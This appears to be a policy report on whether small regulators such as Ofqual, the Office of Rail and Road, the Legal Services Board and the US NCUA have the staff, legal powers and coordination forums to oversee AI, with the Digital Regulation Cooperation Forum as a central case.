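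The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (29 May 2026) contains no complaint about staff or money. According to the plan, the regulator has already introduced new data systems, mandatory staff training and an AI policy to support its own use of AI, along with the in-house tool, which finds relevant or overlooked evidence in large sets of documents and shows its working so that staff can check it. The plan also lists six actions with target dates. One, on using AI to analyse complaints and monitoring data, concerns the regulator's own work. Most of the others concern the industry, including a strategy on digital safety and updated guidance on how railway safety law applies to AI.

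The Office of Rail and Road may have gaps it hasn't reported. Ministers hadn't asked about them, and a regulator may regret telling the companies it oversees that it can't follow their technology. Several of its actions are also attempts to learn how the industry uses AI. It will "explore and report" on how AI is being used when companies apply for authorisation of new trains and infrastructure, and it will study uses of AI across the sector partly "to build our own understanding". It expects to learn much of this from pilot projects run by GBRX, the railway's strategic technology body, so its knowledge will depend quite heavily on what the industry chooses to try out.

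The plan also defines the job narrowly. The Office of Rail and Road writes that its role "is not to regulate AI itself" but to make sure that regulated activities stay transparent, auditable and within the law when companies use AI. Railway companies must manage digital risks through the same safety systems as any other risk, and the regulator checks those systems. On this view, it needs fewer software specialists than a regulator that tests products. How far it can go without them is debatable, because an inspector needs no technical training to confirm that a train operator has written a risk assessment for its AI, but does need some to notice that the assessment is wrong. The regulator wants manufacturers and railway companies to cooperate more on digital safety, which suggests that the companies do not always get what they need from their suppliers.

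Ofqual did not publish its plan until 16 July. According to its announcement, *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, which BATOD, the British association of teachers of deaf children, reposted, the regulatory approach has not changed since 2024. The new paper covers how exam boards and other awarding organisations may use AI and how students' use of it affects assessment.

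Ofqual's 2024 paper shows how a regulator can limit the expertise it needs by taking a precautionary line. Ofqual had told awarding organisations in September 2023 that AI could not be the sole marker of students' work, and three months later that AI was unlikely to be acceptable as the sole remote invigilator. Enforcing a ban takes much less technical skill than deciding which marking systems are good enough. Ofqual also required all of the about 240 awarding organisations to explain how they were managing the risk of students cheating with AI, in an annual compliance statement that they already had to make. A modest budget therefore does not rule out collecting information, although most of the financial regulators in the Cambridge survey have nothing comparable for the risks they worry about.

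The paper contains nothing about staffing or budget, but Ofqual will probably need more of both as it relaxes its precautionary approach. It had planned research into how well AI marks, and its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, now accepts that AI could make marking cheaper and more accurate. To allow AI marking, Ofqual would have to judge particular systems.

*Watchdogs on the lookout for AI experts* (Kenney, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Ofqual was advertising for a director of assessment integrity and innovation at £81,000 a year. The advert referred to "increased leadership capacity" on technology. With employer's costs at the rate in Ofqual's accounts, the post would cost about £115,000 a year, which Ofqual was prepared to pay while its workforce was shrinking. This is stronger evidence of a need than a statement in a plan, because the regulator is paying for what it says it lacks. But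 the director will lead policy, influence government and deal with malpractice, so somebody else would have to test the marking software. Ofsted, which inspects schools, was also recruiting an AI security lead at £70,000, whose main task would be to keep Ofsted's own systems secure.

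## Do small regulators have the legal powers to reach general-purpose AI?

A regulator can hire good technical staff and still have no legal power over the AI product they examine. Four limits can get in the way, and each needs a different remedy:

- the product falls outside the regulator's remit;
- the firm that uses the product is inside the remit, but the company that supplies the model is not;
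- the regulator can act only after something has gone wrong;
- the regulator can act, but cannot get the technical information it needs.

### A tenant asks a chatbot

Suppose a tenant in England receives an eviction notice and asks a general-purpose chatbot what it means. The chatbot wrongly tells her that she must leave by the date on the notice. In fact, a landlord normally needs a court order to remove a tenant who stays. The answer reads like a solicitor's letter, so she moves out.

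No legal regulator can act when a chatbot explains an eviction notice to a tenant. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of work for authorised people, which Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief* lists as advocacy, litigation, conveyancing, probate, notarial work and the administration of oaths. Anyone may do other legal work. If the chatbot's provider conducted the tenant's court case without authorisation, it could be committing a criminal offence, since the restriction applies whether or not the work is done with technology.

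The Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Legal Services Board therefore have no power over the chatbot's provider. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, covers only authorised people and firms. *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review that the Board commissioned from o-x.ai, calls this the "gatekeeper gap", in which regulation protects people who reach AI through a lawyer but not people who use it directly. Finance has a similar but smaller gap because companies need FCA authorisation for most of the financial services that matter to consumers, whereas most types of legal problem involve no reserved work.

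The cross-economy regulators can act against the provider, but not for giving wrong legal advice. The ICO could investigate how the company handles the personal details the tenant typed in, but the mistake concerns housing law, not her personal data. The EHRC could investigate if the chatbot gave worse answers to, for example, disabled tenants, but one wrong answer isn't evidence of discrimination. The CMA could use consumer law against a company that made misleading claims about its chatbot, though a notice that the chatbot does not give legal advice would probably weaken the case.

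Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that Ofcom's powers over AI apply at the point of use, and that some chatbots are at the edge of its remit or outside it. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that searches the live web may count as a search service, while one that answers only from its training probably doesn't. Where the Act does apply, Ofcom deals with illegal content and content that harms children, which doesn't include bad housing advice to an adult.

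The tenant's remaining option is to sue the provider in contract or negligence, but many providers' terms disclaim any liability for what the chatbot tells users, and she would need money for a lawyer. She may also never find out that the advice was wrong. One person from a consumer or advice body told the reviewers that "consumers have no idea who to complain to" after bad advice from an AI legal tool. The Law Gazette reports that users also believe they have more protection than they do.

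Standards do little to fill the gap. The Board's figure that 58% of existing standards are non-binding guidance refers to 135 of the 234 documents the reviewers examined. The share a tenant couldn't enforce is probably higher, because the formal technical standards (11%) and codes of practice (5%) are mostly voluntary too. Binding regulation made up 8%, or 18 documents. However, these percentages cover everything the reviewers collected, including 74 documents with nothing relevant to any of the themes they were studying. In practice, the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have considerable influence over what consumers can ask a chatbot to do. The companies can change those policies whenever they like, and a tenant can't use them to claim compensation.

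### The same question to a law firm

Now suppose the tenant is a client of a law firm and asks the firm's own AI assistant, which runs on the same model. She gets the same wrong answer, but this time she can complain to the firm and then to the Legal Ombudsman, or sue the firm for negligence. The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates the whole firm, including its unreserved work, so it can investigate and discipline the firm. Legal regulators say that practitioners remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

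| Body | General chatbot | Law firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | No power over the provider | Can investigate and discipline the firm |
| Legal Services Board | No power over the provider | Can challenge how the Authority regulates firms |
| Legal Ombudsman | Cannot take the complaint | Can take the complaint |
| ICO | Can investigate the use of her personal data | Can investigate the use of her personal data |
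| EHRC | Can act on discrimination | Can act on discrimination |
| Ofcom | No power over wrong but lawful advice to an adult | No power over wrong but lawful advice to an adult |
| Courts | Claim against the provider, probably facing a disclaimer | Claim against the firm |

The law firm's position is still partly unclear. A client-facing assistant may reply before a solicitor has read the answer, and the reviewers found no agreement on whether firms should check every answer or only a sample. If the assistant is a free tool on the firm's website and the tenant never became a client, her rights may be weaker. But she can at least identify a responsible firm, which a regulator can question.

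If the mistake comes from the model, the Solicitors Regulation Authority cannot order the model's provider to correct it. It could warn every solicitor in England and Wales about the problem, and the prospect of losing law firms as customers might persuade the provider to fix it. That prospect would matter less to a provider with hundreds of millions of other users, and meanwhile the general chatbot could go on giving tenants the same answer.

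The regulator can also require firms to choose their suppliers carefully, and could expect them to use only tools whose sellers promise to report faults and changes of model. A large firm might get such a promise, but a high-street practice that buys a standard subscription has little bargaining power. The legal-software company that supplies the practice may have no better terms with the model's provider.

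### Before the harm, and after it

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the witnesses from Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC to confirm that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Mary-Ann Stephenson said the EHRC could not. William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it has no veto. Breeze did not dispute Chakrabarti's point.

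Three weeks later, Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block a system because of risks in its design. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) records his answer. He pointed to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions that organisations must meet before they use automated decision-making. He said most other regimes check compliance after release. He also said the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works with developers before release to reduce risks. The institute has no statutory footing, and Narayan saw no reason to change its design. It can press a developer to fix a problem it finds, but it has no power to stop a release.

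Some sectoral regulators are better placed to act before harm occurs than the larger bodies that gave evidence. Ofqual, for example, ruled out AI as the sole marker of students' work without having to wait for a bad set of results. The Office of Rail and Road authorises new trains and infrastructure. The MHRA's rules for medical devices also apply before sale, and it increasingly lets makers agree in advance how they will manage later software changes. A regulator that licenses firms or sets conditions on their work can write a rule for AI before anyone comes to harm, if it knows enough to write a sensible one.

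The Solicitors Regulation Authority falls somewhere in between, since it checks law firms before they open but not each tool they adopt. The Legal Services Board (2026) is taking part in a voluntary supervised testing programme, the government's AI Growth Lab, with the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the ICO. They will help legal-technology firms test products before launch. Companies that expect to struggle with the rules have good reason to join, but the provider of a general chatbot, which has no legal regulator, has much less.

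The reviewers heard arguments for and against requiring companies to get an AI regulator's approval before releasing legal tools, though the question of advance approval extends beyond these tools. Consumer advocates wanted approval or certification for tools that give personalised help, while companies warned that the delay and cost would keep useful tools from people who need them. About a third of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help, or get help that is inadequate or late, and for many of them the alternative to a chatbot is no advice.

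### Getting the technical information

To investigate the tenant's complaint about the law firm's assistant, the Solicitors Regulation Authority would want the full conversation, the firm's instructions to the model, the documents the assistant looked up and the version of the model in use that day. The Authority can ask the firm for all of this, but the firm may not have it. The reviewers found no legal services standard that sets out what records of an AI answer a firm must keep, or for how long. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically.

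The model's provider may have some of the missing records, but the Authority cannot compel it to hand them over. Other information doesn't exist in a useful form. For example, nobody can reliably trace one answer from a large language model back to specific training data, so even a regulator with full access might have to test the model's behaviour instead.

The ICO is gaining stronger powers. Malcolm said that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let it compel witnesses to attend and require technical reports from third parties at the provider's expense. A regulator that can make the provider pay could get an expert report that it could not afford itself. The EHRC can also demand evidence, including the data behind a system that may discriminate.

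A small sectoral regulator may be able to manage without powers like the ICO's if it makes the firm using an AI tool responsible for keeping records. If the firm cannot explain a wrong answer from the tool, the regulator can penalise it for using a tool it could not account for. This is simple to enforce and needs no access to the provider, but it is hard on the firm, which may have done everything its regulator asked except obtain information that the provider refused to give. The regulator could reduce the unfairness by publishing a list of the records it expects, so that firms can ask for them before they buy.

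### Are existing powers enough?

Most regulators who have discussed the question publicly think they mostly have the powers they need. Malcolm said the ICO has sufficient powers to intervene. Stephenson said that discrimination by AI was more a problem of capacity than of powers for the EHRC, though she noted that the Human Rights Act does not bind private companies. Breeze said that nothing immediately came to mind that fell outside the remits of all three bodies.

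The chief executive of the Legal Services Board, Mr Orpin, takes a similar view of his own Act. He told Legal Futures that it is "permissive enabling legislation" that allows quite a lot before anyone needs to ask for a new law. On the Board's recommendation, ministers can add to the list of reserved activities or change existing regulators' powers. Mr Orpin has said the case for a formal review of the list is growing, but he has not announced one.

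The example of the law firm's assistant mostly supports the regulators' position, since existing rules identify who is responsible and the client can seek redress without any law on AI. But none of these regulators covers the tenant's complaint about the general chatbot, which is that its advice was wrong. Breeze ran into the same difficulty later in the hearing, when a member asked about misinformation that is harmful but legal. He said that Ofcom had no power over it where adults are concerned and that he knew of no British organisation that did.

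The two answers are easier to reconcile because each witness was judging a different law. The ICO has enough power to enforce data protection law, and the EHRC has enough to enforce most of the Equality Act. Neither witness was asked whether all the laws together cover a given product, and nobody in government seems to have assessed this. In 2023, a parliamentary committee called for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether it was complete, he said he had not seen an overall study and could not speak for regulators outside his department.

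Narayan prefers to start from evidence of particular harms. His example was online safety, where the government found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act. In February it was seeking a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. This approach produces narrow laws about real problems, but it works less well for the tenant, because nobody will report a harm they haven't noticed. Even an Online Safety Act that covered every chatbot wouldn't cover wrong legal advice to adults.

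Adding to the list of reserved activities would be a more direct remedy, but it could restrict more than AI. If ministers reserved advice on evictions, for example, they would also stop housing charities and unqualified advisers from giving it, unless they wrote exemptions. They would also have to decide when a general chatbot is giving advice. The same model can give general information or personal guidance depending on how the user phrases the question, and users mostly don't know the difference. The alternative under consideration is voluntary standards for legal AI tools, which the Board listed as an option in *LSB outlines plans as report shows legal sector's progress*. These could be useful to a careful company, but they wouldn't give the tenant anyone to complain to. In the Board's consumer survey, 57% preferred mandatory regulation to voluntary standards alone.

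### Credit unions and their suppliers

In the United States, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, and can examine their use of AI as part of an ordinary inspection. For example, it sent one credit union a formal letter about an AI program that approved loans instantly without the usual checks, such as verifying income. But it has no right to examine the companies that supply the technology.

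*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the NCUA with three banking regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. When a bank outsources certain services, these regulators can examine the work as though the bank were doing it itself. The NCUA can only check how well a credit union manages its supplier.

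This difference matters more for credit unions than for large banks, because credit unions typically can't afford to build their own AI systems and instead buy them for loan decisions, fraud detection and customer support. If a supplier's lending software started rejecting good applicants at 50 credit unions, the NCUA could question each credit union about its contract and tell it to fix the problem or stop using the software. It could not go to the supplier and examine the fault once for all 50. A banking regulator probably could, at least if the software did the work for a bank. It is less clear whether the regulator's power would reach the developer of a general-purpose model built into the supplier's software.

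Officials at most of the federal financial regulators told GAO that their existing powers were generally sufficient for now. NCUA officials said theirs were not, partly because the agency lacks authority over suppliers. A regulator that says its powers are adequate may be protecting itself from criticism, but NCUA's answer is specific, and its banking counterparts have the power it wants. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting NCUA that power, and Congress had not done so by February 2025.

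The NCUA's chairman, Kyle Hauptman, has since told GAO that the authority to inspect suppliers could reduce the quality and quantity of services that credit unions receive, FedScoop reports. The worry is reasonable, because a supplier facing inspection might raise its prices or drop its smallest customers. But some suppliers also serve banks and may already be subject to examination, in which case a credit union inspection would add less to their costs. Congress is unlikely to act quickly while the head of the agency has doubts.

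GAO also criticised the NCUA's guidance on model risk, the risk that a firm loses money or treats customers badly because a model is wrong. The banking regulators' guidance applies to every type of model and covers testing, independent validation and continuing monitoring. The NCUA's guidance, last updated in October 2016, covered only models of interest-rate risk, and GAO found that it lacked detail even on those. NCUA examiners could consult the banking regulators' guidance but did not have to follow it.

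Limited legal powers only partly explain the NCUA's difficulties. It can write fuller guidance without Congress, and it generally agreed with GAO's recommendation to do so. In March 2026 it reported launching a web page of AI resources for credit unions. GAO judged that the page might help credit unions but did not give detailed guidance on a broad range of models, and it left the recommendation open. Better guidance would help NCUA examiners ask credit unions the right questions, though the credit unions would still have to get the answers from their suppliers.

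### The British regime for critical suppliers to finance

British financial regulators now have direct powers over some suppliers. Parliament created the regime through the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply to "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA usually recommend which suppliers to designate, but the Treasury decides and can act without a recommendation. It makes each designation through public regulations.

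Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the three regulators oversee it jointly. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, they may gather information from the supplier and assess how well its services would withstand disruption. The supplier must identify and manage risks to those services and keep regulators and its customers informed, especially during a serious incident. It must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles that apply to financial firms.

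The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment, data and payment technology (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although about three-quarters of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models.

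Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, so the regime may cover some AI indirectly. But the regulators oversee only a supplier's systemically important services to finance, and the published designations do not show whether those include AI models. The law sets no maximum number of designations, so the Treasury could add a model developer later, although it expects the total to stay small. Financial firms' reliance on bought-in AI may strengthen the case for doing so. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems firms rated as highly important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

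Designating OpenAI would still not make its answers more accurate. Designation is not the same as authorisation, as the regulators explain in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), and their oversight is limited to the resilience of the services. The regime would cover a model going offline and leaving hundreds of banks unable to process claims or payments, but banks would remain responsible if the model gave their customers bad mortgage advice. A similar regime for legal services would have helped the tenant if her law firm's assistant had crashed, but it wouldn't have corrected the mistake about eviction.

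The regime also requires a lot of state capacity. Three of Britain's best-resourced regulators run it together, the Treasury makes the decisions, and the first designations came about three years after the Act. The regulators are still working out who should pay for it. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports a consultation that runs until 19 January 2027. Ofqual or the Legal Services Board would need a new law to copy the arrangement, and neither would have much use for a test based on financial stability.

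Parts of it would still suit a smaller regulator. If most exam boards came to depend on one company's marking model, a failure in August could delay results across England, and Ofqual would have good reason to want information directly from that company. A right to request documents and incident reports from a supplier shared by several regulated firms would cost much less to use than full oversight, and it would have let the NCUA ask about the lending software once instead of 50 times.

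## Do coordination forums help small regulators?

Regulators can set up a coordination forum without waiting for Parliament, which makes it one of the quickest remedies. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that helps regulators deal with new technology, points out that a single AI application can have users in several regulators' fields, so companies may not know which one to approach. Regulators may also need one another's help to spot a weakness in a model that affects several fields.

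Britain's main coordination forum is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). All four of its members are large regulators, so it helps small ones only if its work reaches beyond its members.

### Four regulators and a small team

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the DRCF in July 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. As an example of how their remits can overlap, Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, describes a news website whose consent banner could concern the ICO and the CMA, and whose adverts could concern Ofcom and the FCA.

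Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the forum is voluntary and has no legal status. The members' chief executives meet quarterly and agree a workplan each year. Their decisions must be unanimous and do not bind members. Experts from the four regulators do most of the project work, supported by a core team under the forum's chief executive, Kate Jones.

The DRCF's core team had 16 people in 2024/25, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). The Institute for Government, a think tank that Rijo cites, put the team at around 20 full-time staff by May 2026, some on loan from the members and others employed through Ofcom. The annual report does not give a total budget, but the members normally split the costs equally.

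Splitting the forum's staff costs equally would be hard on a small member. If the 20 staff cost £100,000 each on average, the team would cost £2 million a year, and each of five members would owe £400,000. That is less than 0.2% of Ofcom's budget and 1.2% of Ofqual's, but 7% of the Legal Services Board's. The existing members could agree to charge a small body less, but they would still expect it to lend staff to projects, and the Legal Services Board could hardly spare any.

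### Joint readings of the law

A forum is particularly useful when two laws seem to conflict. The developer of a foundation model can release it for anyone to download and adapt, or keep it private and sell access. Open release might help competition but make it harder to protect any personal data in the model. In March 2025 the CMA and the ICO published a joint article explaining that their rules support both approaches, so developers no longer have to guess whether satisfying one regulator will cause problems with the other.

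The ICO and Ofcom have issued similar statements on how online safety law fits with data protection law, and Ofcom consulted the ICO while drafting its online safety codes. The members have also held workshops on fairness and transparency, two of the government's five AI principles, to find out where their interpretations overlap.

In spring 2026 the members published a paper on agentic AI. A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026) reports that it covers governance, data protection and cybersecurity, consumer rights, and competition. Its main legal point is that an organisation remains responsible for complying with the law, however independently its AI agent acts. A small regulator can adopt that principle without doing its own research, and the legal regulators already apply something like it to solicitors who use AI. But the paper's four areas do not include professional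 licensing, and no legal regulator belongs to the forum. If an agent prepared and filed a tenant's court papers, for example, someone would have to decide whether it was conducting litigation without authorisation.

Members can also put pressure on companies together. On 30 October the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November the members wrote to ministers that some firms had talked to them early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter and approves of its firmness, but notes that citizens using public services are not these regulators' main concern. If four of the country's largest regulators cannot always get AI companies to talk to them before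 a launch, a small regulator acting alone has little chance of doing so.

The DRCF's (2026) plan for 2026/27, published in April, adds a Research Lab to coordinate the members' research agendas, and includes research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) also mentions smart data (the secure sharing of customer data with other companies) and online harms. The consumer research has begun. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026) reports that in June the forum asked which risks consumers would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and which tools could keep the risks tolerable. The Legal Services Board has studied almost the same question for legal AI tools, so combining the two projects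 would clearly make sense.

In September 2025 the forum also received a government grant of £800,000 for a digital library, which the DRCF (2025) says should make the right rules easy for innovators to find and interpret. The announcement mentions only the forum's four members as the regulators behind the library. A company building a legal research assistant would presumably find the data protection rules there, but it might have to look elsewhere for the rules on solicitors.

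### The AI and Digital Hub

The forum's most ambitious service for businesses was the AI and Digital Hub, a year-long, government-funded pilot that began in April 2024. A company whose product fell within at least two members' remits could send a single query and get free, informal advice from all the members concerned. One regulator led the drafting of each answer but had no authority over the others.

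The Hub received 30 applications, according to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). It gave nine organisations a full response and helped another 11 in part. The remaining ten did not meet the entry criteria or dropped out. The Hub also published eight anonymised case studies so that other companies could use the advice. The target for a full response was eight weeks, but full responses took 93 to 169 days, or roughly 13 to 24 weeks.

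Some of the delay arose because regulators were still developing policy on some of the issues and many applicants needed help working out what to ask. Working together also caused delay, because every regulator involved had to approve each draft, and their approval procedures and risk tolerances differed. Staff got faster at agreeing drafts during the year by sharing early versions.

The pilot cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up. The total was more than a fifth of the Legal Services Board's annual budget. It amounts to about £63,000 for each organisation helped, or £141,000 for each full response, which is more than the assumed yearly cost of an AI specialist. A permanent service would spread the set-up costs over more cases, and the regulators can apply lessons from the pilot elsewhere, but it was still an expensive way to answer questions.

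After the pilot, the DRCF continued the Hub in a different form. The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, which the forum had commissioned to evaluate the Hub, recommended continuing it on a modestly larger scale. It thought the best value would come from combining individual advice with services such as regulatory sprints, in which regulators and companies work intensively on one problem. The forum then launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one topic at a time and began with agentic AI. Freshfields' *Turning regulatory clarity into a competitive edge* reports that the DRCF also asked the public which regulatory problems companies faced with agents. Working by topic is probably a better use of the regulators' time, since many companies are likely to have the same questions.

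The pilot's entry rule worked against companies in small regulators' fields. A start-up with an AI tool for marking exams would mainly need advice from Ofqual and the ICO. Only the ICO belongs to the forum, so the start-up would not have qualified unless its product also raised an issue for another member. A company with a legal advice chatbot might have qualified because of data protection and consumer law, but the Hub could not have given it an official answer on legal services rules.

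### What does a regulator outside the forum get?

Independent public bodies can join the forum if their legal powers to regulate digital services overlap significantly with those of existing members, and if all existing members agree. Neither Ofqual nor the Legal Services Board obviously qualifies. The rule made sense in 2020, when members were mainly worried about large online platforms, but it makes less sense now that an exam board and a bank can depend on the same AI model.

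Non-members can take part in three ways. The first is a quarterly roundtable for 13 of them, which in 2024/25 discussed regulators' own supervisory technology, the governance of AI, and new policy and legislation. The 13 included the EHRC, the Gambling Commission, the MHRA, the Electoral Commission and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England. They did not include Ofqual, the Legal Services Board, the Office of Rail and Road or any other regulator of exams, lawyers or railways. The meetings cannot go very deep, because if all 13 attended along with the four members, a two-hour meeting would allow about seven minutes for each regulator.

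Non-members can also join particular projects. The EHRC, Ofgem and the Bank of England took part in the work on transparency, which followed the earlier workshop on fairness. The EHRC also ran webinars for the members' staff on how equality law applies when public bodies adopt AI. Although the EHRC's budget was frozen and the members were much richer, this was probably a good use of its time, because staff at Ofcom or the FCA who understand equality law may notice discrimination that the EHRC has no staff to look for.

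A small regulator that needs help could find it harder to join. The terms of reference describe project partners as organisations with significant subject-specific interests and expertise in digital technology. Ofqual has an interest in whether a marking model treats students fairly, but it might want to join because it lacks the technical expertise. The members could interpret this description broadly, and the invitation to the EHRC suggests that they value legal as well as technical knowledge.

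The third way to take part is to respond to the forum's consultations. Its October 2024 call for ideas on the next year's work drew 47 responses, only about three of them from regulators. Some respondents asked the forum to work with a wider group of regulators on AI, and in its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) the DRCF promised more partnerships with non-members.

Most of the training is for members. More than 1,000 people attended the forum's staff sessions in 2024/25, and graduates can work for more than one member regulator. The DRCF and the UK Regulators' Network jointly run a mentoring scheme for digital skills, which had 37 participants. The network might suit small regulators better because its membership is wider, but it also has a small team. The six objectives in its 2026/27 plan include supporting the transition to net zero, helping vulnerable people and making regulation an attractive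 career, and none is specifically about AI (UKRN, 2026).

Admitting every regulator to the DRCF would be the simplest way to include the small ones, but it would slow decisions down. The Hub struggled when up to four regulators had to approve an answer, and a forum of 17 that still required unanimity would struggle more. Bringing in small regulators only for projects that concern them would be easier. Ofqual could join the ICO and the EHRC to agree what evidence an exam board should have before it uses AI in marking, without having a say in the members' work on online advertising.

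### Powers and confidential information

A forum gives its members no new powers and no authority to combine their existing powers in a single investigation. The ICO and the CMA could work closely together on the chatbot that misadvised the tenant, but neither would gain any power over the quality of its legal advice. Members can agree who should investigate first or avoid asking a company the same question twice, but each regulator must still reach its own decision under its own law.

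Confidentiality rules also limit what forum members can share. When a regulator uses its powers to obtain a company's records, the law often prevents it from passing them on. Joining a forum doesn't change this, so the regulator still needs a legal gateway, a provision that permits disclosure to a particular body or for a particular purpose.

Suppose the FCA examines a bank's AI system and finds that the underlying model gives worse answers to people who write in imperfect English. An exam board uses the same model to mark essays, so Ofqual would want to know. If no gateway covers Ofqual, the FCA would need the bank's permission to send Ofqual the test results. Without it, the FCA could publish a general warning that did not identify the bank, or explain its testing method to Ofqual, which could then ask the exam board to run the same test. Sharing the method may be the most useful option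 for a small regulator, since Ofqual could reuse it but would learn little about essay marking from the bank's records. This is much more likely to happen if staff at the two regulators already know each other.

Even the four members' 2025/26 plan included a review of the legal gateways and of how regulators use them in practice. The summary of that year's work in the DRCF's *Annual Reports* lists research, events and the Thematic Innovation Hub but does not mention the review.

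Where Parliament has legislated for cooperation between regulators, it has mostly involved large ones. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which gave the CMA new powers over the biggest technology companies, also provides for coordination with other digital regulators. The CMA has signed memorandums of understanding on this with the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority. It also regularly meets the other DRCF members to discuss issues it may take up. Exam and railway regulators have no equivalent arrangements, even though the CMA's decisions about a large AI provider could affect companies in their sectors.

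The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered the DRCF only "a small step" and thought regulation still lacked overall coordination, according to UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021). It wanted Parliament to create a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. Rijo reports that the government refused in March 2022, partly because a body that could direct regulators might blur their independence and accountability.

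The committee also wanted to expand the forum, as a minister acknowledged in a July 2022 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Regulation*, 2022). Expansion would probably have helped small regulators more than a power to settle disputes, because they rarely have disputes with Ofcom or the FCA. Small regulators would also have had some reason to share the government's concern, because the largest regulators might have dominated a board that could give orders. Parliament could instead pass a much narrower law that lets named regulators share test results and incident reports about AI models. This would help with the essay-marking problem and leave each regulator in charge of its own decisions.

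### Forums in other countries

Canada, the Netherlands, Ireland and Australia have also set up forums of digital regulators. *Collaborative Oversight*, an essay on the website of Canada's communications regulator, describes their purpose as sharing insights, data and policy approaches to online platforms. The table shows which fields the founding members cover.

| Country | Forum | Fields of the founding members |
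|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Competition, data protection, communications |
| Netherlands | Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform | Competition and consumers, financial markets, data protection, media |
| Australia | Digital Platform Regulators Forum | Competition and consumers, communications and media, online safety, privacy |
| Ireland | Digital Regulators Group | Competition and consumers, communications, media and online safety, data protection |
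| Canada | Canadian Digital Regulators Forum | Competition, broadcasting and telecoms, privacy |

All five are cooperation arrangements between existing authorities, not new regulators with powers of their own. The DRCF appears to have the most developed organisation, with its own chief executive and core team. The Australian forum has produced working papers on algorithms and large language models, similar to the DRCF's papers on new technology.

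The five forums also have similar members. Competition and privacy regulators sit on all of them, and most of the other members oversee communications, media or finance. None of the forums began with a regulator of exams, legal services or railways. Ireland's forum does not include a wider range of bodies, although smaller countries might be expected to do so because they have fewer specialists.

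In June 2023 the DRCF launched the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, whose work is mostly discussion. More than 300 people attended a workshop held with the OECD in Paris in November 2024, and members agreed afterwards to continue sharing knowledge and cooperating on issues that cross their remits. A small regulator could learn from a foreign counterpart that has already tested a similar product. But the network covers digital regulation in general, and an exam regulator might get more from meeting other exam regulators.

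### Is joint work good value?

Supporters of forums argue that they cost little and spread skills. The DRCF estimates that its joint AI research alone probably saved each member £200,000 in 2024/25, or £800,000 in total. It doesn't explain the calculation, and the saving is real only if all four regulators would otherwise have paid for similar studies. Joint research could still save money by avoiding duplicate work. The forum surveyed 750 businesses that develop or use generative AI and separately questioned 4,000 consumers, which would have been wasteful for each regulator to do alone.

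A small regulator would save less money, because it probably would not have paid for such a survey, but it can read the results for free. The members have also compared notes on their own use of generative AI, as SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026) describes, and published some of what they learned. This is a fairly large benefit for a regulator with one or two people who understand the subject, but much less useful to one with nobody to read the papers or attend the roundtable.

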